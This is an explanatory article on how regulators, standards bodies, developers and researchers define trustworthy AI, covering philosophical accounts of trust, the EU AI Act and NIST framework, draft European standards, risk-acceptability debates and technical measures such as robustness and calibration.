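# Trustworthy AI: how regulators, developers, users and affected people define it, and whether it must come before deployment

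## What do trust, trustworthiness and deployment mean for AI?

Trustworthy AI is the usual name for artificial intelligence that people have good reason to depend on. The term became common in policy in 2019, when an expert group working for the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a forerunner of the EU's AI Act. Hardly anyone opposes the goal, but people disagree about what it requires, and they often don't notice because they use the same word.

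Suppose a hospital's dermatology department buys software that classifies photographs of skin lesions as benign or cancerous. The company that built the software is the provider, and the hospital, which uses it in its own work, is the deployer. A regulator decides whether the company may sell the software, and wants documents that an inspector can check. The developers want the classifications to be right as often as possible. The dermatologists are the users, and they need to know when to overrule the software, even with a full waiting room. The patients are the affected people. Most of them will never see the software, but they suffer the harm if it misses a melanoma.

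### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

The most widely used definition of trust comes from a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. A patient who has software check a suspicious mole is in a position to trust it, since a mistake could seriously harm her. A developer who runs the same software on archived photographs has nothing at stake and so is only testing it. The definition also separates trust from prediction. When a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, so they keep bad news to themselves rather than make themselves vulnerable.

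To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will do its job. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machinery, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust makes reliance more likely, but workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a machine. A dermatologist may trust the software but skip it because it takes too long to open, or doubt it but follow it because she is tired.

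People can even rely more on a source they trust less. In think-aloud sessions and interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI, which was available at any hour and let them make mistakes in private. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do give a reason to be careful with usage figures, since heavy use of a product may reflect convenience more than trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also points out that counting how often people accept a system's advice does not separate those who followed the advice from those who had already reached the same answer.

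In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the one who receives it. Writers on AI use the word "trustworthiness" less strictly. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found it used both for an objective attribute of a system and for people's perception of that attribute. The difference matters in practice because a survey can measure the perception, but assessing the attribute requires examining the software and the company behind it. In the strict sense, trustworthiness is the attribute, meaning the qualities of a system and of those who run it that would justify trust even if nobody trusted them.

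### What people look for in someone they trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman reduced a long list of qualities that make someone trustworthy to three. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable, so a firm that consistently pursued profit at all costs would lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejects that principle. Their example is an employee choosing a mentor. A capable and honourable mentor with no attachment to the employee might still report mistakes the employee had confessed, for the good of the company. A kind mentor who does not understand the company might accidentally wreck the employee's career.

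Lee and See adapted the scheme to machines, matching ability, integrity and benevolence with performance, process and purpose:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its record. For the hospital, this is how many cancers the software catches and how many false alarms it raises.
- Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Software that had learned to look for the ruler that doctors lay beside worrying moles would score well for a bad reason.
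- Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intention. A tool meant as a second opinion for specialists may be a poor replacement for them.

The translation is weakest at purpose. Lee and See acknowledged that machines have no intentions, and that loyalty and benevolence are most central to trust between people. They answered that automation embodies its designers' intentions. That is reasonable, but it means trusting the company rather than the software. Mayer and colleagues defined benevolence as excluding the profit motive, so a patient may conclude that a software vendor lacks it.

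### Trust in a contract

Saying that someone trusts an AI system doesn't specify what they trust it to do. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) specify this with a "contract", which is any explicit or implicit expectation about how the system will behave. In their account, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts the risk of being wrong.

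One product can be subject to many contracts, some of which can be found in official lists of trustworthy properties. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) uses skin-cancer software as an example of excellent test results, comparable with those of doctors and often better. Yet some of these systems perform significantly worse on dark skin. The same software can therefore meet the contract "classify the test images accurately" and violate the contract "work equally well for every patient", so nobody can say whether it is trustworthy without specifying for what and for whom.

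To trust a model's accuracy, a user needs a way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which an overall score does not provide. Jacovi and colleagues imagined a model that gets half its yes-or-no answers right, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation shows which kinds of case it gets right, a user can sensibly trust it on those.

Jacovi and colleagues called trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, one can imagine changing the system's real capability and ask whether the trust would change too. If the dermatologists trust the software because its screens look polished, they would trust it just as much after the provider made the underlying model much worse, so their trust is unwarranted. This could happen in medicine. Jacovi and colleagues cited a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their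 accuracy. They also described an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, secretly make the model worse or better, and then measure trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of it was warranted.

For Lee and See, trust is calibrated when its level matches the system's capability. Whether trust is warranted depends on where it came from, though many writers use "calibrated" and "warranted" interchangeably. A doctor who trusts good software because she likes the logo has the right amount of trust by luck, and that trust may be misplaced after the next update. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) also allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. Lee and See added that trust should be specific to particular functions and conditions. If a diagnostic tool is less accurate on dark skin, a dermatologist who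 trusts it equally for every patient may miss cancers in dark-skinned patients, even if her trust is right on average.

Because trust and trustworthiness can each exist without the other, four situations are possible.

| | The system is trustworthy for the task | The system is not trustworthy for the task |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | They use it and benefit | Misuse: they rely on it too much, and errors pass unchecked |
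| **People do not trust it** | Disuse: a useful system stands idle | They avoid it, with good reason |

Lee and See illustrated misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse was the paper mill, where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. The harm from too little trust is easy to underestimate because an unused controller leaves little trace, whereas a grounded ship prompts an investigation.

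The bottom right-hand cell usually gets too little attention. Jacovi and colleagues argued that if a system cannot keep a contract that matters, its developers should want users to distrust it on that point. A campaign to raise trust in all AI would make users in this cell worse off.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting software. On the common view, trust is reliance plus something else, which shows in how people react when things go wrong. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, repeat an example from the philosopher Annette Baier. Immanuel Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. An alarm clock that fails to ring may likewise disappoint its owner without betraying them.

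Zanotti and colleagues set out the objection as follows: an entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or honours moral obligations towards the person who trusts it. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations, so the concept does not apply to them and they can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group that wrote the EU guidelines, called their guiding idea, trustworthy AI, "conceptual nonsense". *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) likewise concludes that doctors and patients can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) adds the political worry that calling a machine trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

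Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues (2025) accept this argument. In *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, they propose that people rely on AI but trust the designers, developers and deployers behind it, who can answer for failures. This fits how patients already behave. A patient may trust her physician but not the hospital, or trust an unfamiliar physician because she trusts the hospital. She doesn't need an opinion of the equipment in either case. But a modern AI system has many people behind it. If the software misses a melanoma, the provider can blame the hospital's cameras and the hospital can blame the provider's tests, and the patient may not know whom she was supposed to trust.

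Zanotti and colleagues would rather keep the phrase "trustworthy AI" and give it its own meaning. They argue that trust between people and trust in AI both arise where someone is vulnerable, and that both require more than reliability. For AI, the additional requirements include fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Their motive is practical, since a regulator who spoke only of reliability might look no further than test scores. The proposal is useful, though a sceptic could demand fairness and transparency without mentioning trust. Reliability also covers part of the skin-tone problem, because the system is unreliable for one group of patients.

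The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that artefacts have functions, that these functions bring norms, and that an artefact can be trustworthy by meeting those norms. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues doubt that a tool can have obligations in the sense trustworthiness requires. They leave open whether some AI system could ever be a person, but ask people to be consistent about whether they treat a system as a person or a tool. In the document that describes the character it wants for its model Claude, the company Anthropic often discusses Claude as if it were a person, so it at least makes sense to talk of trusting Claude. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to be safe because it has no agency, so the case for it should rest on reliability alone.

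For most practical purposes, the first reply is the best because it keeps what is right in the objection and makes clear that two kinds of evidence are necessary. Tests can establish that software is reliable, but whether its makers deserve trust depends on their record, their incentives and what happens to them if they are wrong. Confusing reliability with trustworthiness also has practical consequences. According to Isaac (2025), in *Navigating Trust in Transformative Technologies*, developers may use "trust" to mean justified confidence in a whole process, while users take it to mean something closer to faith in a person, which discourages questions.

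### Stages of deployment

Deployment means putting a system to use, usually in stages. During internal use, only the provider's staff have access, but this already carries some risk with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Under limited access, chosen outsiders such as testers or a few customers can also use the system, and the provider can still withdraw it. In a pilot, the system does real work within set limits. For example, the hospital might run the software in one clinic for six months while a dermatologist also reads every image. General release makes the system available to the public or to any buyer.

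Wide deployment means either general release or routine use across a whole service, so a hospital group that switched on the software in all its clinics would have deployed it widely even if the public had never heard of it. Providers can also skip stages. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it run, goes straight to general release and cannot take the model back. The labels describe the provider's exposure better than the patient's, because an error can harm a patient as much in a pilot without a second reader as in full deployment.

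The stages matter because they yield different evidence. Jacovi and colleagues compared test sets, which are collections of cases with known answers, with data from live use. Developers can design a test set to check one contract, such as equal accuracy across skin tones, but its cases never quite match those that arise in live use. Data from live use are the most realistic available, but nobody controls which cases appear, and the correct answers may be missing. Some of the best evidence about a system is therefore available only after people have begun to depend on it.

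### Two meanings of "trust first"

The demand that trust come before deployment can be about trustworthiness or about trust itself. In the first sense, someone must show that a system meets stated safety requirements before it is widely deployed. In the second, the people who will use the system or bear its consequences must first be willing to depend on it.

According to Tropmann-Frick and colleagues, the EU's AI Act makes trustworthiness a precondition for entering the market, while the European Commission also invokes trust to promote acceptance of AI across society. A system can easily meet one of these conditions without the other. Patients might distrust skin-cancer software that had excellent trial results, yet accept medical advice from a popular chatbot that nobody had tested for that purpose.

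Acceptance is the harder of the two to require in advance. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues criticise public bodies and technology companies for trying to repair a "public trust deficit" in medical AI, an approach they consider ineffective at best. The four combinations above suggest one reason, since persuasion can raise trust without changing the software. Tropmann-Frick and colleagues report one sociological view that trust grows out of interaction with a system and is not a prerequisite for it. If so, a ban on all use until people trusted the system would deny them the experience they need to develop that trust, although a pilot could provide some of it.

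Evidence cannot simply replace acceptance, however. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on African traditions of relational ethics to argue that legality, robustness and technical reliability are essential for trust in healthcare but not sufficient, because people also expect moral responsiveness and accountability. Even if a trial shows how many melanomas the software will miss, the hospital still won't know whether its patients are willing to run that risk, or who is entitled to decide for them.

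## How do regulators and standards bodies define trustworthy AI?

Official definitions of trustworthy AI describe properties of systems and of the organisations behind them, because inspectors can check these by looking at documents, test results or a stop button. The definitions mostly leave aside whether anyone trusts the system, since inspectors can't check attitudes in the same way. The listed properties are similar across governments, but there is disagreement about how much of each is enough.

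### The EU's seven requirements

In 2019 the European Commission's expert group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) trace how this idea passed into legislation in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*. The group split its definition into seven requirements, and the AI Act, which became law in 2024, turned some of them into duties. Most of these duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a university place or a public benefit.

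| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Main counterpart in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, on human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 9, on risk management, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, on the quality of data; privacy itself falls mostly under data protection law |
| Transparency | Article 13, on information for deployers, and Article 50, on telling people that they are dealing with AI |
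| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No article of its own; Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mainly voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | No article of its own; duties to keep technical documentation, logs and a quality management system |

The requirements that an engineer can build and document were carried over most fully into the Act's binding articles. Fairness became largely a duty to check data for bias. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must look for biases in its data that could lead to discrimination, but no article defines a fair shortlist. The Act's preamble still lists all seven requirements as non-binding principles.

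The guidelines accepted that ethical principles can conflict, but held that nobody may weigh certain rights, such as human dignity, against other goods. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, they said, developers should not build or use the system in that form. Engineers still use the list, which Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues (2026) cite in *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, a German technical specification.

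### NIST's seven characteristics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks in 2023. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics and takes several of its definitions from international standards:

- A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Skin-cancer software validated on hospital photographs may not be valid for snapshots from patients' phones.
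- It is safe if it does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment.
- It is secure if it can prevent unauthorised access and use. It is resilient if it withstands unexpected events, or at least degrades safely when it cannot.
- It is transparent to the extent that people who interact with it can get information about it and its outputs, even if they do not realise that they are interacting with it. NIST pairs transparency with accountability, which it does not define beyond stating that accountability presupposes transparency.
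- It is explainable if someone can describe the mechanisms by which it works, and interpretable if people can tell what its output means given its purpose.
- It is privacy-enhanced if it respects the norms that safeguard people's autonomy, identity and dignity, for instance by limiting observation.
- It is fair, "with harmful bias managed", if it addresses harmful bias and discrimination. NIST warns that reducing bias does not guarantee fairness, because a system whose predictions are balanced across demographic groups may still be unusable for people with disabilities.

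NIST puts "valid and reliable" at the base of its diagram of trustworthy AI characteristics because it considers this necessary for trustworthiness. Good privacy protection and clear explanations are of little use to a patient if the software misses her melanoma. Validity and reliability are not sufficient, however, and NIST considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable. The diagram places accountability and transparency alongside all the other characteristics. Transparency doesn't guarantee that a system is accurate or fair, but outsiders have trouble checking without it.

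According to NIST, trustworthiness is a spectrum and is only as strong as its weakest characteristic. This is hard to reconcile with its advice on trade-offs, since a trade-off means accepting less of one characteristic to get more of another. NIST partly resolves this by adding that all seven characteristics rarely matter in the same setting. One trade-off it describes is that techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, which can then affect fairness. If a hospital has few photographs of melanomas on dark skin, blurring the data to protect those patients could make the software less accurate for them.

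NIST does not say how to settle such conflicts. The answer depends on the values at stake, and whoever decides should do so openly and explain why. People must also choose the measures and the thresholds. NIST expects a designer or developer to see the characteristics differently from a deployer. For example, the provider of the skin-cancer software might call it valid because it passed on a test set, while the hospital might want to know how well it will work with its own cameras and patients.

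The framework therefore mostly supplies a vocabulary and sets no test that a product could fail. That vocabulary may also change. NIST says on its website that it is revising the framework, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The passage on fairness seems the most likely to change.

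### Shared words with different meanings

ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 glossary of AI terms from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, rather than as a fixed list of qualities. The requirement that this be verifiable usefully excludes systems that merely have a good reputation. But stakeholders expect different things. For example, an employer may expect hiring software to save time, while a rejected applicant may expect her application to get a second look.

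The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has five principles for trustworthy AI, which it adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024:

- inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
- human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
- transparency and explainability
- robustness, security and safety
- accountability

China's official ethical norms of 2021 pair "trustworthy" with "controllable" and explain both mainly in terms of human control. They say people should be able to refuse an AI service, stop interacting with it, or suspend the system. This is closer to the EU's requirement of human agency and oversight than to NIST's treatment of validity and reliability as the base of trustworthiness.

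Governments that have adopted the same principles can mean different things by them. In *Trust Issues*, Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco (2024) compared ten policy documents from five countries that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI: Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six terms appeared consistently: accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency.

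The Canadian documents define fairness as procedural fairness, an established idea in Canadian law. Someone who applies for a government decision has a right to an impartial decision-maker, a decision without undue delay, a chance to respond and an explanation. The other four countries define fairness partly as the absence of discrimination, which the Canadian documents do not discuss. Only Japan names protected categories such as age, gender and race. All four countries also give affected people a role in judging whether a system is fair.

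Suppose a benefits agency uses software that treats men and women alike but rejects claims without giving reasons. The software could pass a test for discrimination but fail the Canadian standard. If the agency then explained decisions promptly and offered a hearing, it would meet much of the standard, even if the software still rejected one ethnic group's claims more often for no good reason.

Definitions of accountability vary as much, although all five governments want humans to answer for the harm AI systems cause. Australia, Canada and Japan expect someone to be able to intervene when a system causes harm. Australia, Japan and the UK want the affected person to take part in the accountability process. Australia and the UK stress that person's ability to challenge a decision, and Australia mentions possible compensation. Only Canada and the UK specify who is responsible when a government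 agency uses AI. In Canada it is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, and in the UK data protection officers are responsible for data risks. An agency could therefore call its system accountable because staff can switch it off, even if a wrongly rejected claimant has nobody to complain to.

Toney-Wails and colleagues concluded that the countries broadly agree and could overcome their differences. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, was less optimistic about the same comparison, concluding that the definitions vary enough to affect interoperability and the sharing of technology between countries. Both conclusions can hold, because governments can agree that AI should be fair without agreeing on what fairness means, and a company that sells one product in five countries needs to know which kind of fairness to build. The comparison covers policy documents, some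 of which are voluntary, and the American ones date from 2020, so it is a better guide to how governments use the words than to current law.

### From words to requirements

The EU tries to settle such questions with technical standards. When its Official Journal cites a European standard, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is developing a set of standards for the AI Act, including a draft titled "AI trustworthiness framework" (prEN 18229).

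StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a call for experts, lists the five subjects the Commission wanted the framework to cover: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The framework therefore has no part on fairness or privacy, despite its title. The committee is dealing with bias and data quality in separate standards.

Logging is the most concrete part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* draft of May 2026, which requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. An event is any change of state or circumstances, such as a drop in prediction accuracy or a change in security status, or an expected change that fails to happen. The logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was working and check that it was still the version that went on the market and still doing the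 job it was sold for.

The draft ties the amount of logging to the possible harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. In hiring, for example, an applicant may learn only months later that the software misread her employment history. If the logs are gone by then, nobody can tell whether a faulty update caused the error. For systems that recognise people's faces at a distance, the draft also requires recording the period of use, the reference database, the input data and the people who reviewed the matches.

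Transparency in the Act is mainly for deployers. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) explains that Article 13 requires a system to be clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. VDE, a German engineering association that sells advice on complying with the Act, lists what the instructions for use must contain, including the system's capabilities and limitations, planned changes, maintenance needs and arrangements for human oversight. The second part of the framework is meant to turn this into detailed requirements. An employer would learn from such instructions if its hiring software did badly on applicants with foreign qualifications. The applicants have no right to the instructions and depend on other rules, such as data protection law, for an explanation of an automated decision.

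The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight require much more than a person's presence. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 paper, sets out what Article 14 of the Act requires of overseers. They should understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its outputs correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. They must also be able to ignore an output, override it, or stop the system safely.

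The third part of the draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, distinguishes three kinds of human oversight: reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in when an alert sounds, and watching continuously. It has sections on how quickly an overseer must react, what to do when no human could react in time, overload, and testing for automation bias. Testing for automation bias is valuable because an employer could otherwise satisfy the rule on paper with a recruiter who approves every ranking the software produces.

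The standards on accuracy and robustness are the furthest behind. DIN began its projects on both only on August 4, 2026. These two subjects come closest to "valid and reliable", which NIST treats as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. With the standards late, national authorities have issued interim advice, such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor.

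### Is trustworthy the same as acceptably risky?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that the AI Act conflates trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk, citing the Commission's 2021 draft. The draft required high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before reaching the market, to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. The requirements behind that assessment were meant to keep out "unacceptable" risks, and any risks remaining after all precautions had to be "acceptable". In effect, the draft treated a system as trustworthy if somebody had judged its remaining risks acceptable.

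Laux and colleagues consider it futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market, because they see trustworthiness as something that institutions have to establish and then maintain through repeated controls, communication and accountability. If they are right, no assessment can fully meet a demand to establish trustworthiness before deployment.

They also object that the Act mostly leaves developers to decide what counts as acceptable, although this is a question of values and developers have a commercial interest in the answer. For many high-risk systems, the provider can choose an internal check instead of an outside audit. The people who bear the risk may see it very differently from the experts, and they often cannot avoid it, especially in public services. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and abandoned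 it after widespread criticism. People with a history of suffering discrimination may reasonably distrust an approval that satisfies everyone else.

Research finds that people who trust institutions also tend to accept the risks those institutions manage, but it is unclear which causes which. Either answer is a further problem for anyone who hopes the Act will increase trust. If trust causes acceptance, the label will work only if people already trust the Act and its enforcers. If acceptance causes trust, the results of AI in use and people's general attitude to the technology will matter more than the label.

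A regulator can concede part of this and still defend the Act. A product law has to either allow or forbid a sale, so it needs a threshold, and a threshold of zero risk would forbid almost everything. The current law also addresses much of the objection about time. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, risk management is a continuous process over the system's whole life, and providers must take account of data from its use. The assessment before sale is therefore the first of several checks, although a buyer who sees only the mark on the product may not realise that.

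There is also a good argument for the CE mark, provided that the checks behind it are sound. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* treats the Act as a system of governance that uses risk to assign "proxies of trustworthiness". High-risk systems carry the same CE mark as toys and kettles, and public authorities oversee the process behind it. Few people can examine a kettle's wiring, and even fewer can examine a neural network, so they need someone else to do it.

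A regulator might also reply that the Act promises trustworthiness, not trust. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) criticizes the Act for having no explicit policy goal for human trust. But the Commission can make only limited use of this reply, because its 2020 White Paper, which preceded the Act, called for rules that would give citizens the confidence to take up AI.

The objection about who judges is the hardest to answer. The final Act gives people a right to complain to an authority and, for some decisions, a right to an explanation, but both come after the system is in use. The draft standard on risk management, in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* edition of May 2026, defines acceptable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". It describes consulting affected people, or organisations that represent them, as useful when providers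 set their criteria, but it leaves the criteria to the provider and specifies no acceptable levels. The views of affected people may count when assessing whether a system interferes with a fundamental right, but they do not decide it.

Laux and colleagues wanted laypeople to have a larger role. One option from their paper, described in The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?*, is to give laypeople seats on the boards that assess risk. Their criticism on this point still applies to the draft standard, under which a company that sells hiring software could consult a trade union, record its objections, and then judge the risk acceptable anyway.

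### How much risk reduction is enough?

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called this unworkable, because a provider can always take one more precaution. They preferred a standard of reasonableness like the one in negligence cases, where courts weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of a precaution and its effect on the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of five kilometres per hour would prevent many deaths, but hardly anyone would accept it because it would make driving much less useful.

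Europe had already tried the stricter wording on medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs when deciding how far to reduce risk. The standards body ISO, working with the Commission, then clarified that Europe did not allow economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost analysis in a separate document. In practice, showing that a device matched the "state of the art" came to count as proof that its maker had reduced risk as far as possible.

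Fraser and Bello y Villarino feared the same for AI. The "state of the art" may be whatever the big companies do, and companies change their practice for commercial reasons. Google, for example, announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to take so that it would not fall behind OpenAI.

Fraser and Bello y Villarino acknowledged that the strict wording has advantages. It signals that the regulator will not tolerate recklessness, and it gives companies less room to resolve every doubt in favour of saving money. Under a reasonableness test, technologists have to weigh other people's rights against costs before a system is even in use. As a compromise, they suggested the safety engineering rule "as low as reasonably practicable", which generally excuses a company from a precaution only when the burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

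The difference is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a redesign of some hiring software would spare one applicant a year from wrongful rejection, a harm that everyone agrees to value at €15,000, and that the redesign would cost €20,000 a year:

- Under "as far as possible", the provider must carry out the redesign, and would have to even if it cost €2 million.
- Under a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the provider may stop, because the redesign costs more than the harm it prevents.
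- Under "as low as reasonably practicable", the provider must carry out the redesign, because €20,000 is not grossly out of proportion to €15,000. At €2 million it could stop.

The final Article 9 adopted none of these standards outright. Providers must identify "reasonably foreseeable" risks, and the article covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Within those limits, they must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The European Parliament had wanted "reasonably judged to be acceptable", but the final clause omits "reasonably". Legal scholars still disagree about whether the final wording lets a provider weigh costs against benefits. On a strict reading, the provider must carry out the €2 million redesign because it is technically feasible, while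 on a looser one it may decline even the €20,000 version.

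## How do AI developers and researchers define trustworthy AI?

Developers and technical researchers tend to define trustworthy AI by properties they can measure, because a legal duty to make software robust doesn't specify how robust is enough or how to check whether a new version is better than the last. The companies that build frontier models have added their own definitions in documents that set out how a model should behave and why they consider the remaining risk low.

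### Turning trustworthiness into numbers

According to Mehrotra and colleagues, computer scientists who work on trustworthy AI have concentrated on robustness, generalisation and interpretability. Calibration also matters, especially to a user deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

A model is robust if it keeps working when its input is disturbed, whether by accident or on purpose. For example, a tester can search for a change to a photograph that is too small for a person to notice but flips the model's answer from "cancerous" to "benign". Robust accuracy is the share of photographs that the model still classifies correctly after the worst change the tester could find within a set limit. The score depends on that limit and on how hard the tester searched.

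Generalisation is performance on data unlike the data the model learned from. If the provider trained the software on photographs from three hospitals, a tester can try it on photographs from a fourth, with different cameras and patients, and see how far accuracy falls. The result will look better than it should if some photographs are in both the training and test sets, which is a common mistake.

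Interpretability is harder to score. Suppose the software highlights the part of the photograph that supposedly led to its answer. Researchers can ask whether a dermatologist finds this explanation plausible, and whether it is faithful to what the model computed. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, for instance if it highlights the mole when the model was using the ruler beside it. One test of faithfulness is to blank out the highlighted area. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong.

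A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. (Calibrated trust, by contrast, is a property of the person using it.) Suppose the software classifies 1,000 photographs. It reports 90% confidence on 600 of them but gets only 480 right, which is 80%. It reports 60% confidence on the other 400 and gets 240 right, which is exactly 60%. A common summary, the expected calibration error, averages the gaps and weights them by the number of photographs:

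(600 ÷ 1,000) × 10 points + (400 ÷ 1,000) × 0 points = 6 percentage points

An airline software developer told Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (*Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, 2026) that an AI tool may get eight answers out of ten right, but its users can't rely on it if they don't know which two are wrong. Good calibration would help with this problem, but it isn't enough. If 5% of lesions are cancerous, software that reports a 5% chance of cancer for every photograph is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish melanomas from freckles.

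Most of these measures also need somebody to supply the right answers. Developers of hiring software often check how well its choices match past hiring decisions, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out. If past managers overlooked good applicants with foreign qualifications, software that repeated their mistake would still score well. After reviewing 183 publications, Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* that technical requirements such as robustness have established metrics and test procedures, but requirements that concern people, such as fairness and human control, often also call for ethical, legal and cultural judgement.

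Combining several measures into one score also requires a judgement about how much each should count. Suppose one hiring product scores 95 out of 100 for accuracy and 70 for fairness, while a rival scores 85 for both. The first product wins by 88.75 to 85 if accuracy counts three times as much as fairness, but loses by 85 to 82.5 if they count equally. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that there is no correct set of weights, so whoever picks them partly decides which product counts as trustworthy.

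### What researchers study

Researchers and governments emphasise different parts of trustworthiness. Toney-Wails and colleagues compared documents from five governments and found that accountability was among the most frequent terms. They also searched the titles and abstracts of about 2.3 million AI papers from 2010 to 2021 for terms based on NIST's framework. They found at least one term in 322,209 papers, and accountability was the least used. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, compared with 14,812 for reliability.

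The counts for the popular terms probably overstate the interest in trustworthy AI. Toney-Wails and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each term. Nearly two-thirds of those that mentioned bias used the word in a technical sense unrelated to discrimination, such as "inductive bias", the assumptions that let a model generalise from examples. Only about half of the papers on safety were about making AI safe, and the rest used AI to make something else safer, such as a building site.

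Most of the papers on accountability discussed the idea and its importance without proposing a way to achieve it in a particular case. It partly makes sense for technical researchers to leave accountability to others, because a better algorithm can make software more reliable but can't give a rejected applicant someone to complain to. Still, engineers looking for help in the technical literature will find far more on reliability than on accountability. The counts end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so the balance may have changed.

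Researchers who specialise in AI ethics have almost the opposite priorities. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed papers from 2018 to 2025 at two conferences, AIES and FAccT, that bring computer scientists together with lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. They found 241 papers that used the word "trustworthiness". After removing six extended abstracts, they screened the other 235 and kept only 43. Papers that called for trustworthy AI without defining, measuring or modelling it did not qualify, and neither did literature reviews. The 43 papers had seven themes:

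- transparency as a foundation of trustworthiness
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- people's tendency to see AI systems as human
- ethics, including fairness and respect for what users intend
- wider effects on society, including regulation and accountability for harm
- justified reliance on a system's reliability and robustness
- established definitions, including those of Mayer, Lee and See, NIST and ISO

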